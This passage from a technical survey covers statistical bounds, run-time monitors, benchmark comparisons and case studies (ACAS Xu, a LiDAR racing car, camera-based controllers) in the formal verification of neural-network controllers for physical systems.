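The bound requires no knowledge of the network or the environment and doesn't depend on the number of state variables. It applies to any specification for which a finite run is enough to determine whether the run satisfies it. With the same 1,000 runs, raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.999% only raises the bound from 0.69% to 1.1%. Reducing the bound takes many more runs. To show that p is below one in a million at 99.9% confidence, engineers need about 6.9 million runs without a violation. They can still compute a bound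 if some runs violate the specification. One violation in 1,000 runs raises the bound at 99.9% confidence from 0.69% to about 0.92%.

The bound holds only for the sampling distribution. If some starts are up to c times as likely in operation as in the test, the bound grows to cε. In the faulty loop, a docking station that always released the system between 1.6 and 1.6001 would cause a violation every time. The runs must also be independent, so runs from a falsification search can't be used, because each start depends on earlier results. If engineers retrain the controller after seeing the results, they need a new set of runs.

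A finite set of samples can prove that the specification holds from every initial state if we also know how fast ρ can change between samples. Lip-Verify uses a Lipschitz constant to bound this change, but proving that such a constant is valid requires a model.

### Conformal prediction and a change of distribution

The previous bound uses only the signs of the robustness values. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past observations into a bound on the next one, also uses their size. Engineers draw K initial states from the sampling distribution, run the system from each, and sort the robustness values of these calibration runs. A new run whose initial state comes from the same distribution is equally likely to take any place in the order, so its robustness is below the r-th lowest value with probability at most r/(K + 1).

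With K = 999 sampled trajectories and r = 10, the next trajectory's robustness is at least the tenth-lowest sampled value with probability at least 99%. When the original small loop runs for three steps from uniformly sampled initial states, the tenth-lowest value is typically about 0.626.

This 99% is an average over the calibration runs as well as the new one, so an unlucky set of calibration runs can leave a lower probability for every later trajectory. The earlier bound is looser because it limits the violation probability for the particular controller under test at a stated confidence. With r = 1, conformal prediction gives a 0.1% chance that the next robustness is below all 999 earlier values, compared with 0.69% for the earlier bound.

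If the distribution changes, the guarantee can disappear completely. Suppose the calibration starts are uniform on [1, 2], but in operation every start lies between 1 and 1.01. Their robustness values all lie between 0.625 and 0.62625, so a threshold of 0.62625 that should hold 99% of the time never holds. (φ is still satisfied here, but a formula with a narrower margin might not be.)

Part of the guarantee still holds if the change between calibration and operation is limited. If the probability of every set of trajectories changes by at most d, the 99% falls by at most d, so d = 0.05 leaves at least 94%. More calibration runs cannot reduce d, so engineers need some other reason to believe it is small.

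### Learning a certificate from finitely many trajectories

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a certificate network V on sampled trajectories and bound how often it fails on new ones. For safety over T steps, V must satisfy the same sign conditions as a barrier function on I and on the bad set. V may rise along a trajectory, but any increase in a single step must be less than 1/T of the gap between its highest value on I and its lowest value on the bad set. V therefore cannot rise from the first value to the second within T steps.

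The bound relies on a compression set, which is a subset of the N trajectories from which the training algorithm would produce exactly the same certificate. If the set contains only k trajectories, the other N − k did not influence the certificate and in effect served as tests. As it trains, the algorithm finds the trajectory that most violates the conditions and adds it to the set if the correction for that trajectory conflicts with the correction for those already in the set. If the final certificate still violates the conditions, the algorithm removes the compression set from the training data and starts again, but the removed trajectories still count towards k.

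The failure probability is then at most ε with confidence 1 − β, where ε lies between k/N and 1 and solves

(β/2N) Σ C(m,k)/C(N,k)·(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᴺ + (β/6N) Σ C(m,k)/C(N,k)·(1 − ε)ᵐ⁻ᴺ = 1.

The first sum runs over m from k to N − 1, the second runs from N + 1 to 4N, and C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. For N = 1,000 and β = 0.00001, the bound is about 1.8% for k = 1, 3.6% for k = 10 and 16% for k = 100. φ holds on every trajectory that meets the certificate's conditions, so the bound also applies to the probability that φ fails.

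The experiments used 1,000 trajectories and the same β. The table compares the certificate bound with the direct method of checking φ on each trajectory.

| System and specification | Certificate: bound | Time | Direct check: bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two state variables, reach | 2.6% | 15,915 s | 1.1% | 2.5 s |
| Two state variables, safety | 4.4% | 7,490 s | 1.1% | 6.0 s |
| Two state variables, reach-avoid | 3.5% | 14,924 s | 1.1% | 6.0 s |
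| Eight state variables, safety | 1.9% | 0.28 s | 1.1% | 2.3 s |
| Two state variables, some starts unsafe | 38.7% | 32,360 s | 3.8% | 4.4 s |

In the last row, only about 1.3% of new trajectories violated φ. A bound of 38.7% corresponds to a compression set of roughly 300 trajectories, so the method had to discard nearly a third of its data to find a certificate. For estimating the risk alone, the direct check gave a tighter bound in every case and was usually much faster. The certificate is useful mainly if engineers want the function itself, such as for designing a controller later. None of the test systems had a neural controller, but the method could be applied to one because it needs only trajectories.

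Rickard and colleagues also compare their method with an earlier one that proves the universal claim from samples. For a two-variable motor, the earlier method needed 257,149 samples and known Lipschitz constants to conclude with 99% confidence that the motor is *always* safe. Theirs needed 1,000 trajectories to conclude with the same confidence that the motor is unsafe with probability at most 1%. They present the smaller number as an advantage, but the guarantee is also weaker. On a system with four state variables, though, even 10¹⁹ samples gave the earlier method no useful confidence, while their method bounded the probability of unsafe behavior at 2% with 1,000 trajectories.

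### ROVER: black-box policies and a regulator

*ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for a regulator who can watch a robot but not inspect its software. The regulator writes safety rules in STL, collects trajectories and computes their robustness values. For each rule, ROVER reports the average robustness, the worst value and the average robustness among violations. The regulator weights the rules by importance and sends recommendations to the designer, who retrains the controller.

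The tests used a driving policy in Mario Kart and a small wheeled robot, with 100 runs per case and three rules each.

| Rule | Satisfied before | Satisfied after | Worst robustness before | Worst robustness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game: stay below 90 kph | 30% | 83% | −12 | −10 |
| Game: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% | −19 | −19 |
| Game: no acceleration in a sharp turn | 87% | 95% | −2.14 | −2.14 |
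| Robot: no long, sharp turns | 9% | 36% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% | −1.66 | −0.88 |
| Robot: move away from obstacles within 50 steps | 45% | 67% | −0.23 | −0.22 |

These figures give an average gain of 39.5 percentage points, not the 43.8% in the abstract. The abstract also reports a 27% improvement in smooth navigation for the physical robot. That number matches the simulated gain from 9% to 36%, and the section on the physical robot reports a smoother path but no success rate.

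The feedback helped the designers, but it is much weaker as evidence of safety because Sakano and colleagues give no confidence bounds and do not address coverage or rare events. If the 100 game runs are independent, one violation of the track rule is compatible, at 99.9% confidence, with a violation probability of up to 8.9%. The worst run was as bad after retraining as before. The game runs all used the same goal and conditions and differed only because the policy picks its actions partly at random, so they provide no evidence about other starting states.

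### Monitoring during operation

A run-time monitor checks only the current trajectory. The simplest kind evaluates φ on the states so far. It can report that a car has come too close to the one ahead only after this has happened. For "answer every request within 3 seconds", it may have to wait 3 seconds after a request, and if the specification had no deadline, it could never report a violation.

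A predictive monitor uses a given or learned model to forecast future states and warns before the system violates its specification. Manganaris and colleagues also describe monitors that use no temporal formula and instead check for known types of failure or for states unlike the training data. Researchers have used such monitors on real one-armed and two-armed robots.

Conformal prediction can give a forecast a safety margin. Engineers record how much the predicted robustness exceeded the true robustness in each calibration run. If this excess was at most 0.2 in 990 of 999 runs, then the true robustness in a new run is at least the prediction minus 0.2 with probability at least 99%. The monitor therefore accepts a prediction of 0.5 and warns at 0.1. If it makes a new prediction at every step, the calibration should use the largest excess in each run, because otherwise the 99% covers only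 one of the predictions. The guarantee may also fail after an intervention, because the trajectory no longer resembles the calibration runs.

A warning must also leave enough time to act. A car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop. If the monitor and brakes together take 0.2 seconds to respond, the warning must come at least 81 metres before a stationary obstacle. A monitor that only checks the current distance against a 10-metre limit would warn too late for the car to stop.

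#### Checking a certificate on the way

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, apply the same idea to a barrier function that nobody has fully verified. Their monitor repeatedly checks the function on the states that the system could reach soon, rather than over the whole state space. The monitor needs the environment model and limits on the controller's actions, but not the controller itself.

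Suppose the monitor reads the state every e seconds and the backup system needs h seconds to act. Each check must then finish within e seconds and cover the next 2e + h seconds. A check that begins at time t may end as late as t + e, and its result must hold until the next check ends, possibly at t + 2e. At t + 2e, the backup still has h seconds of verified time in which to act. With e = 0.1 and h = 5, each check must cover the next 5.2 seconds.

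For a ReLU barrier network, the monitor computes an over-approximation of the reachable states. If this set includes a bad state, the monitor finds a point on the barrier's boundary between the current state and a bad one. It checks the barrier conditions on the region around that point where the network is linear, and then on neighbouring regions, each reached by switching a single neuron between active and inactive.

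The test case is one satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a control interval of 0.1 seconds. A static verifier proved a barrier network with two layers of eight neurons in 50 seconds and one with four layers in 253 seconds. It returned no result within two hours for eight layers of 16 neurons, and it found a network with 16 such layers invalid after 6 seconds. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for all the networks, even when predicting 20 seconds ahead. On the invalid network, it raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs when predicting 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when predicting 20 seconds ahead. The set of possible states grows with the prediction time, so many of these warnings may concern states that the satellite would never have entered.

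The timing argument requires *every* check to finish on time, and an average below 16 milliseconds does not establish this. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks can take longer near the boundary of the safe region, where the system has least time to spare, and that the backup may then act too late. They also don't explain whether each check covers every action the controller could take within the stated limits. A sound check would have to, because the barrier conditions contain the controller's action, which the monitor does not know in advance.

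### Trading guarantees for scale

In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues expect progress to come from carefully giving up strong guarantees. Many verification tools accept only small or medium-sized networks with piecewise-linear units, whereas current robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which are much larger and are structured differently. They also argue that certainty about the future is rarely possible outside the laboratory, where engineers have to learn models from data. They consider the most feasible approach to long tasks in such settings to be probabilistic guarantees over short periods, renewed by run-time checks.

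This argument is strong where no usable model exists. A proof that covers every initial state but relies on the wrong equations may be weaker evidence than 1,000 runs of the real robot, because the runs at least include the effects of its worn tyres and delayed sensors.

Even with a violation probability of only 0.69%, a fleet that starts 10,000 times a day would violate its specification 69 times a day on average. Showing that the probability is a thousand times lower takes about a thousand times as many runs. Failures can also depend on conditions that are rare in the test distribution. The airship in the section on certificates did not crash in its test flights, although particular sequences of gusts could make it crash. If storms produce those sequences, the test flights understate the risk, and the universal check is more reliable evidence.

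Engineers can combine the two approaches in the Simplex architecture, where a monitor switches from a large, unverified network to a verified backup controller. The network then needs no proof, and the backup can be simple enough to verify with the methods of the earlier sections. However, the backup's proof must replace the initial-state set I with one that contains every state in which the monitor might switch controllers, including states reached through the network's errors.

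## Tools compared on the same benchmarks

Most running times given so far come from papers that introduce a new method, and the method's developers also chose the test problems. In ARCH-COMP, the developers of rival tools attempt the same problems. The 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues covers four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) and 12 benchmarks, some of which have several controllers or scenarios. All the tools ran on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. Each team chose its own settings for every benchmark. The organisers do not rank the tools, and warn that the benchmarks are a compromise that may favour some tools.

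All four tools compute reachable sets forward in time. The table covers 12 of the instances, with times in seconds. A dash means the tool's results table has no entry for that instance.

| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 | proved, 2.9 | proved, 0.1 | proved, 0.5 |
| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 | proved, 10.5 | – | proved, 7.1 |
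| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 | proved, 0.6 | falsified, 0.03 | proved, 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | unknown, 5.6 | proved, 67 | – | proved, 825 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | falsified, 5.6 | falsified, 1.2 | – | falsified, 0.4 |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 | falsified, 6.1 | – | falsified, 1.9 |
| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 | proved, 3.2 | contradictory, 0.9 | proved, 7.2 |
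| Quadrotor | proved, 33 | proved, 3,466 | – | unknown; smaller I proved, 9.5 |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved, 412 | proved, 135 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 | proved, 22 | proved, 33 | proved, 7.6 |
| CartPole | smaller I proved, 227 | unknown, 6.5 | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 | – | – | unknown; smaller I proved, 7.5 |

The results from CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach never contradict one another, here or on the remaining instances. A programming error could make a false claim look proved, but three groups using different algorithms are unlikely to make the same error, so this agreement is useful evidence that the tools are implemented correctly.

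A dash in a results table can mean that the tool failed. JuliaReach's developers write that their tool cannot verify the standard navigation controller, but their results table omits it. Counting only the listed results would therefore make a tool look more successful than it is.

The tools' running times differ most on the quadrotor benchmark. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, six of which start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4, and the controller must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 within 5 seconds and keep it there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour, even though it analysed them in parallel. It probably took longer because, unlike CORA, it loses precision when it converts between the sets it uses for the network and those it uses for the physics, and has to split the initial set to recover that precision.

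CORA did worse on the double pendulum, returning "unknown" for the "less robust" controller after less than six seconds. CROWN-Reach proved the claim for that controller by splitting the set of initial states into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach did so with 72. CORA might have succeeded with more splitting.

### Proofs of slightly different claims

A "proved" entry can refer to a smaller initial set, a different loop or a different environment from the one in the benchmark.

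In the CartPole benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, acting every 0.02 seconds. Between 8 and 10 seconds after the start, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all be within 0.001 of zero, so a proof has to cover 500 decisions by the network. None of the four tools has proved this for the published initial set. CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank every initial interval to 40% of its length, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues nevertheless single out docking as the benchmark that is still unsolved.

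JuliaReach's quadrotor proof uses initial intervals a hundred times shorter than the original ones, so it covers only a trillionth of the original volume, little more than a single starting state.

immrax changes the loop by assuming that the controller reacts continuously, which is why it alone falsifies the single pendulum. immrax's proofs also concern the continuous loop, so its very short times for cruise control are not directly comparable with the others.

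#### The attitude-control entry

For attitude control, where a network steers the rotation of a rigid body, immrax's result is unclear. The results table marks the claim as falsified, but the immrax team writes that it verified the benchmark. The previous year's *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) contains the same contradiction and also reports that immrax found counterexamples.

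The immrax team's own account is probably right. The team describes a simulated trajectory that violates the specification for the pendulum, but presents only a computed reachable set for attitude control. The benchmark's wording may have caused the mix-up, because after defining the set that the system must avoid, the description says the aim is to show that "the above specification does not hold". Sasaki and colleagues cite both benchmarks as cases where continuous feedback changed the outcome, but only the pendulum result supports this.

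#### One pilot instead of all pilots

In VerticalCAS, the collision avoidance system from the section on decidability, the specification covers every sequence of accelerations the pilot may choose. The competition instead tested the tools on two fixed rules, in which the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closer together. CORA and CROWN-Reach were tested on both rules, and JuliaReach only on the first.

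| Initial descent | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | proved | proved |
| 22.5 ft/s | proved | falsified |
| 25.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 ft/s | falsified | falsified |

A violation under either rule refutes the full claim, because the pilot is free to follow that rule. A proof under the "worst" rule does not establish the full claim, because the acceleration that is worst for the next second may lead the network to give better advice afterwards, so a milder one could prove more dangerous. The competition results therefore do not settle the full claim for a descent of 19.5 feet per second. The VenMAS proofs in the section on decidability cover all three accelerations for the same starting states.

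The violations are also less alarming than they sound, because the specification checks only the vertical distance between the aircraft, and only for the first 10 seconds. A near mid-air collision means the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. These encounters begin 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so a violation means they are at nearly the same altitude at least 15 seconds before they meet, when they may still have time to separate. For the same reason, a proof does not cover the moment when they meet.

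#### An uncertain output scale

A benchmark's description can leave even the controller ambiguous. In the benchmark of a cart with a rotating weight, one controller ends in a sigmoid, and the written description multiplies its output by 11 to get the action. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024), in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report*, note that CROWN-Reach instead used 22·(output − 0.5), which they describe as the version used in the competition. A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1, so the written formula would let the controller push in only one direction, while the other formula allows actions from −11 to 11. The 2026 description still has the first formula, so anyone who follows it would verify a different controller from the one CROWN-Reach used.

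### Why spacecraft docking remains open

In the docking benchmark, one spacecraft approaches another, and its speed must stay below a limit that falls as it gets closer:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance.

The controller must keep to the limit for 40 seconds. It has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and acts only once a second, and the physics is linear. Simulations suggest that the controller keeps to the limit, but neither CORA nor JuliaReach could prove this for the full initial set.

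The specification that Sasaki and colleagues blame, the only nonlinear one in the competition, cannot be the whole explanation. CORA's reachable set grows explosively over time, which is a problem with tracking the control loop, regardless of the specification. JuliaReach also proves the same specification when the initial velocities are half as large.

The narrow margin at the start is probably just as important. The initial set includes a corner where both position coordinates are 70 and both velocity components are 0.28. The speed there is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so the robustness value is at most 0.007. If a tool overestimates that speed by 2%, the set it computes includes states that violate the specification. Halving the velocities raises the margin from 0.007 to 0.205.

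### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The navigation benchmark tests whether training can make a controller easier to verify. A robot starts near (3, 3), must avoid a square obstacle, and must be in a goal region around the origin after 6 seconds. The benchmark has two controllers with the same task and the same structure, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

The developers trained the standard controller by ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights using individual states. For the robust controller, they represented the uncertainty about each state as a set and adjusted the weights using the network's output over the whole set. Training on sets presumably discourages the sharp changes in action between neighbouring states that make enclosures of a network's output loose.

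CORA needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the standard controller, but only 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 pieces and took 135 seconds for the standard controller, compared with 25 pieces and 22 seconds for the robust one. JuliaReach and NNV, a tool that took part until 2025, could verify only the robust controller.

The effect is large and appears in all four of these tools. Its exact size is less certain because the benchmark has only one controller of each kind. CORA's developers also helped invent the training method, which may partly explain why CORA benefits so much. Sasaki and colleagues don't compare how well the two controllers drive, so the training method may reduce performance. Even so, for an engineer who can still retrain the network, the method is a more promising way to get a proof than waiting for a better tool.

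On the double pendulum benchmark, the "less robust" controller passes and the "more robust" one fails, but they have different specifications. The "less robust" controller must keep all four state variables between −1.7 and 2 for one second, while the "more robust" one must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. Every variable may start as high as 1.3, so the "more robust" controller has much less room above the starting states. The results therefore don't show which controller is better or easier to verify.

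### Changes since 2019

The 2025 competition used the same benchmarks and the same type of server, so its results are comparable. None of the four returning tools gave a different answer in 2026. The main change is that JuliaReach became faster. Its time fell from 2,399 to 825 seconds for the double pendulum, from 232 to 66 for the cart with a ReLU controller, and from 16 to 7 for the unicycle. Its developers had reworked their software after changes to the Julia compiler slowed the old version, so some of this gain may be restoring lost speed.

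Small differences in time mean little. Sasaki and colleagues describe CORA's and immrax's times as broadly comparable with the year before, but CORA's time for the airplane rose from 2.7 to 6.8 seconds and immrax's for cruise control rose from 0.07 to 0.12 seconds.

NNV's absence in 2026 did not reduce the number of solved instances, because other tools had also solved every instance that NNV solved in 2025. NNV was also slow on some of these instances. On the single pendulum in 2025, it used 1,400 pieces and took 99 seconds, while JuliaReach used 12 pieces and took 11 seconds.

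CORA made more progress between 2024 and 2025. It verified the standard navigation controller for the first time, and its time for the quadrotor fell from 215 to 30 seconds. The 2024 competition also included GoTube, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe as a statistical method run at 90% confidence. GoTube reported CartPole as verified, and docking from an initial set with half the radius. These results have the same check mark in the tables as the other tools' proofs, but at 90% confidence the bounds may fail in as many as one run in ten. Robust training made no difference to GoTube, which took about 5 seconds for each of the two navigation controllers.

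The first competition was much smaller, with three tools and five benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) says that each team ran the benchmarks on its own computer. NNV had no result for three of the five because it could not handle a controller that switches between two fixed forces, ran out of memory on another system, and did not yet support controllers with more than one output.

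Two of the original instances are still in use. On the unicycle, Sherlock took 329 seconds in 2019 on an ordinary computer with 8 GB of memory, and three tools now take between 7 and 11 seconds. On cruise control, *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) reports 305 seconds for NNV. NNV took 27 seconds in 2025, and JuliaReach now takes half a second. Faster hardware accounts for some of these gains, but probably not for the 600-fold drop on cruise control.

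The controllers have hardly grown, however. The largest in 2019 had 500 hidden neurons. The largest whose size Sasaki and colleagues report is the docking controller, with 512, and no tool has proved the docking claim. The tools' developers have made proofs faster and tighter for small networks but have not yet shown in this competition that their methods work for large ones.

### Tuned settings

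The teams ran their tools with settings they already knew to work well, and the reported times do not include the work of finding those settings. For example, JuliaReach's error tolerance ranges from 0.000000001 for the pendulums to 0.5 for docking, and its developers split the initial set into 240 pieces for the cart but only 21 for the unicycle. Teams have had the same 12 benchmarks since 2024 and can tune their settings on them, because the server shows the results immediately after they submit a tool.

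A sound tool proves only true claims, but it may need tuning to prove them. The discrete-time comparison by Akinwande and colleagues gives an idea of how much tuning might matter. CROWN-Reach proved only one of the six claims in that table, whereas its own developers proved the original versions of all six in the competition. CORA needed 60 seconds for cruise control in the comparison and 3 in the competition. Both tools proved the quadrotor claim only in the competition.

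The change to discrete time and the different hardware may explain part of this gap. Still, an engineer with a new controller and no experience with these tools should probably expect results closer to those of Akinwande and colleagues. A better test would give every team unseen controllers and allow only one attempt with default settings.

### Small networks and simple formulas

No controller in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers. The airplane controller has the most inputs, 12, and sends the most signals to the environment model, six, but it violates its specification. JuliaReach found a violation within seven control periods by starting from the highest value in every dimension. The VerticalCAS networks have nine outputs, but these are only scores for choosing one advisory, which is the environment model's single input. The competition therefore contains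 no proof for a controller that sends six separate signals to the environment model. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifiers can analyse larger networks in isolation, and that the repeated interaction between controller and physics may be what limits the closed-loop tools.

Each specification in the competition requires the state to avoid a set, stay inside one, reach one, or do some combination of these, over a horizon of at most 40 seconds. None requires the controller to respond to repeated requests or visit several places in order. The competition therefore provides no evidence about the methods for general temporal formulas or about certificates that guarantee a property for all time.

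Richer formulas would also require more precise benchmark statements. The organisers currently distribute each specification as plain text, and each team translates it for its own tool. They suggest a standard file that would define the initial set, the specification, the control period and how the controller connects to the environment model. Such a file could have prevented the confusion about attitude control and the cart's sigmoid controller. It would also make it harder for a team to replace sample-and-hold with continuous feedback unnoticed.

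## Case studies of aircraft, cars and cameras, and the limits of the model

The competition's benchmarks exist only as equations and network files, so nobody has to check a proof about them against a physical machine. Researchers have also studied networks proposed for real aircraft, a small car in a real hallway, and controllers that steer by camera.

### Collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft

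ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or reports that there is no conflict. The original design looks up its advice in a huge table. An early prototype compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 ReLU networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network runs.

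These networks became a standard benchmark for open-loop verifiers. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, instead tried to prove that the closed loop avoids collisions. They used assumptions that made the task easier for the networks. The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the unmanned aircraft follows every advisory immediately. Encounters begin with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. A collision occurs when they are within 500 feet horizontally and have no vertical separation left.

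The method adds a rounding step in front of the networks, so all states in a small cell produce the same advisory. The networks then have finitely many inputs, and the algorithm can run them on each one without analysing their weights. The algorithm starts from the collision states and steps back one second at a time, keeping only the cells where the networks would have given the advisory that leads to the collision. If it reaches a valid starting state, it replays that encounter without rounding. If the replay is safe, it makes the cells smaller and tries again.

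The search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the unmanned aircraft is slow and the first advisory comes too late. In another, the aircraft is already leaving the path of an intruder behind it when the networks turn it back into that path.

Random simulation would have made the system look much safer. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude and 150 million with their altitudes converging. About one in 88,000 runs ended in a collision in the first case, and about one in 21 million in the second. In none of these collisions was the unmanned aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

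For speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the algorithm proved safety in 32 minutes. This proof is weaker evidence than the collision counterexamples, because it applies only if the aircraft's software includes the rounding step, and it checks the distance only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in less than half a second, so they could collide between checks. Each counterexample is a specific trajectory of the original networks, so neither limit applies to it. The counterexamples assume ideal conditions, but they still show that the system fails any requirement that includes those conditions.

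An earlier method needed 227 processor-hours to prove safety for a simpler system with both speeds fixed. With the same fixed speeds, Bak and Tran's method took 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, or at most about two processor-hours. But the earlier method, unlike theirs, can account for sensor errors and pilot delay.

Later work extended this kind of analysis to vertical advisories. VerSAILLE also found unsafe networks there, this time with a proof about the physics in continuous time.

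### A racing car in a hallway

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) compared proofs with real runs of a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car drives at up to 2.4 metres per second through a hallway with a right-angle turn. A network reads LiDAR distances ten times a second and sets the steering. The car can start anywhere in a 20-centimetre range and must stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds.

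The verification tool, Verisig, had to analyse the sensor as well as the car. A ray that points near a corner may hit either of two walls, and Verisig must follow both possibilities. If a ray is almost parallel to a wall, a tiny uncertainty in the car's heading makes the measured distance very uncertain. The network accounted for about a tenth of the computing time. With 21 rays, Verisig cut the starting range into pieces of 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres and took an average of 1 to 2.5 hours per piece. With 41 rays, still far fewer than the real scanner's 1,081, two of the 100 pieces were unfinished after 24 hours.

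Ivanov and colleagues then drove the car ten times with each of the twelve 21-ray controllers, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then in the unmodified hallway. The table gives their combined results. DDPG and TD3 are the reinforcement-learning algorithms used to train the controllers.

| Controllers | Number | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, unmodified hallway |
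|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 7 | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Not verified | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Trained with DDPG | 6 | 54 of 60 | 22 of 60 |
| Trained with TD3 | 6 | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

One verified controller crashed in all ten runs in the unmodified hallway because of LiDAR errors. When a surface reflects a ray away from the scanner, the scanner registers no obstacle in that direction. The proofs were correct, but the sensor model they used did not include this error.

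When the surfaces were covered, the verified controllers avoided a crash in 91% of runs overall and the others in 90%. These totals don't support the paper's conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour under those conditions. In the unmodified hallway, the training algorithm was a much better predictor of success than verification was. How hard a controller was to verify may be more informative than whether it was verified. The two verified DDPG controllers needed the smaller pieces, which suggests that they react sharply to small changes in their inputs, and they completed only 2 of their 20 runs in the unmodified hallway.

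Ivanov and colleagues reproduced much of this behaviour in simulation by removing five rays near the turn, but they could not train a controller that coped with the missing rays. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* (2021), Ivanov and other colleagues later used a separate network for each type of track segment and proved that a simulated car completes any sequence of five segment types. The proof is no longer limited to one turn and 7 seconds, but it does not solve the problem of reflections.

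### Replacing the camera

A LiDAR distance can be calculated with a formula, but no formula lists all the images a camera might record from a given position, because the images also depend on light, weather and dirt. To verify a controller that uses images, researchers replace the camera with a model that takes the state, and sometimes a few extra numbers, and returns an image.

#### Learned image generators

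In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied the taxiing aircraft from the section on temporal formulas. They trained a generative adversarial network, or GAN, on 10,000 simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway. In a GAN, one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers, called latent variables, that account for differences between images taken in the same state. It returns an 8-by-16-pixel greyscale image.

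Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with four inputs instead of 128, which ordinary verifiers can handle. Using 16,384 cells, Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states. They also proved that it stays near the centre line from 16 seconds onward.

The proof covers only images the generator can produce. The controller came from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, in which Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) had already found sequences of image disturbances that make the aircraft leave the runway. Those sequences don't contradict the proof, because the generator may be unable to produce the disturbed images. Katz and colleagues measured how much the generator misses by computing the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can produce. These distances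 can be used to compare two generators, but they don't bound how differently the controller might react to a real image and the closest generated one.

Later work produced tighter proofs and handled larger images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) joined several steps of the loop into one network, which let the verifier track the relation between state and action. For the aircraft, the older method's final reachable set was 175% larger than the new method's. The paper also introduced an emergency-braking problem, in which a car must stop before a stationary obstacle. The new method left 38% of the starting cells in that problem undecided.

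Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, decided all 10,000 cells by combining simulation, forward and backward reachable sets, and splitting. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. The computation took 1,043 GPU-hours for a car with two state variables and a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image. Perhaps no controller could stop the car in time from some of the failing cells.

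For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with a smaller generator whose latent variables represent physical conditions such as lighting. The proof is easier to interpret because it covers a stated range of these conditions. They may change at every step, so the proof also covers flickering light. The new generator has 29,000 parameters instead of 3.86 million and reproduces unseen simulator images more accurately. After 550 GPU-hours, the procedure had decided about 82% of the cells. Almost all of the undecided cells were ones it had not yet tried.

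*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) instead allows only one image per state. It removes the variation that a GAN's latent variables introduce, which it treats as spurious. This keeps the reachable sets small, but the resulting proof does not cover changes in the image caused by weather.

#### Geometric camera models

If the scene is simple enough, engineers can calculate the camera image. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft approaching a runway. It expresses the equations of a pinhole camera as a ReLU network with hand-calculated weights. For each pixel, the network tests whether an edge of the runway crosses one of the pixel's four sides. A ReLU network cannot exactly compute the division that perspective requires, so the paper describes the aircraft's state by the positions of the runway's corners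 in the image.

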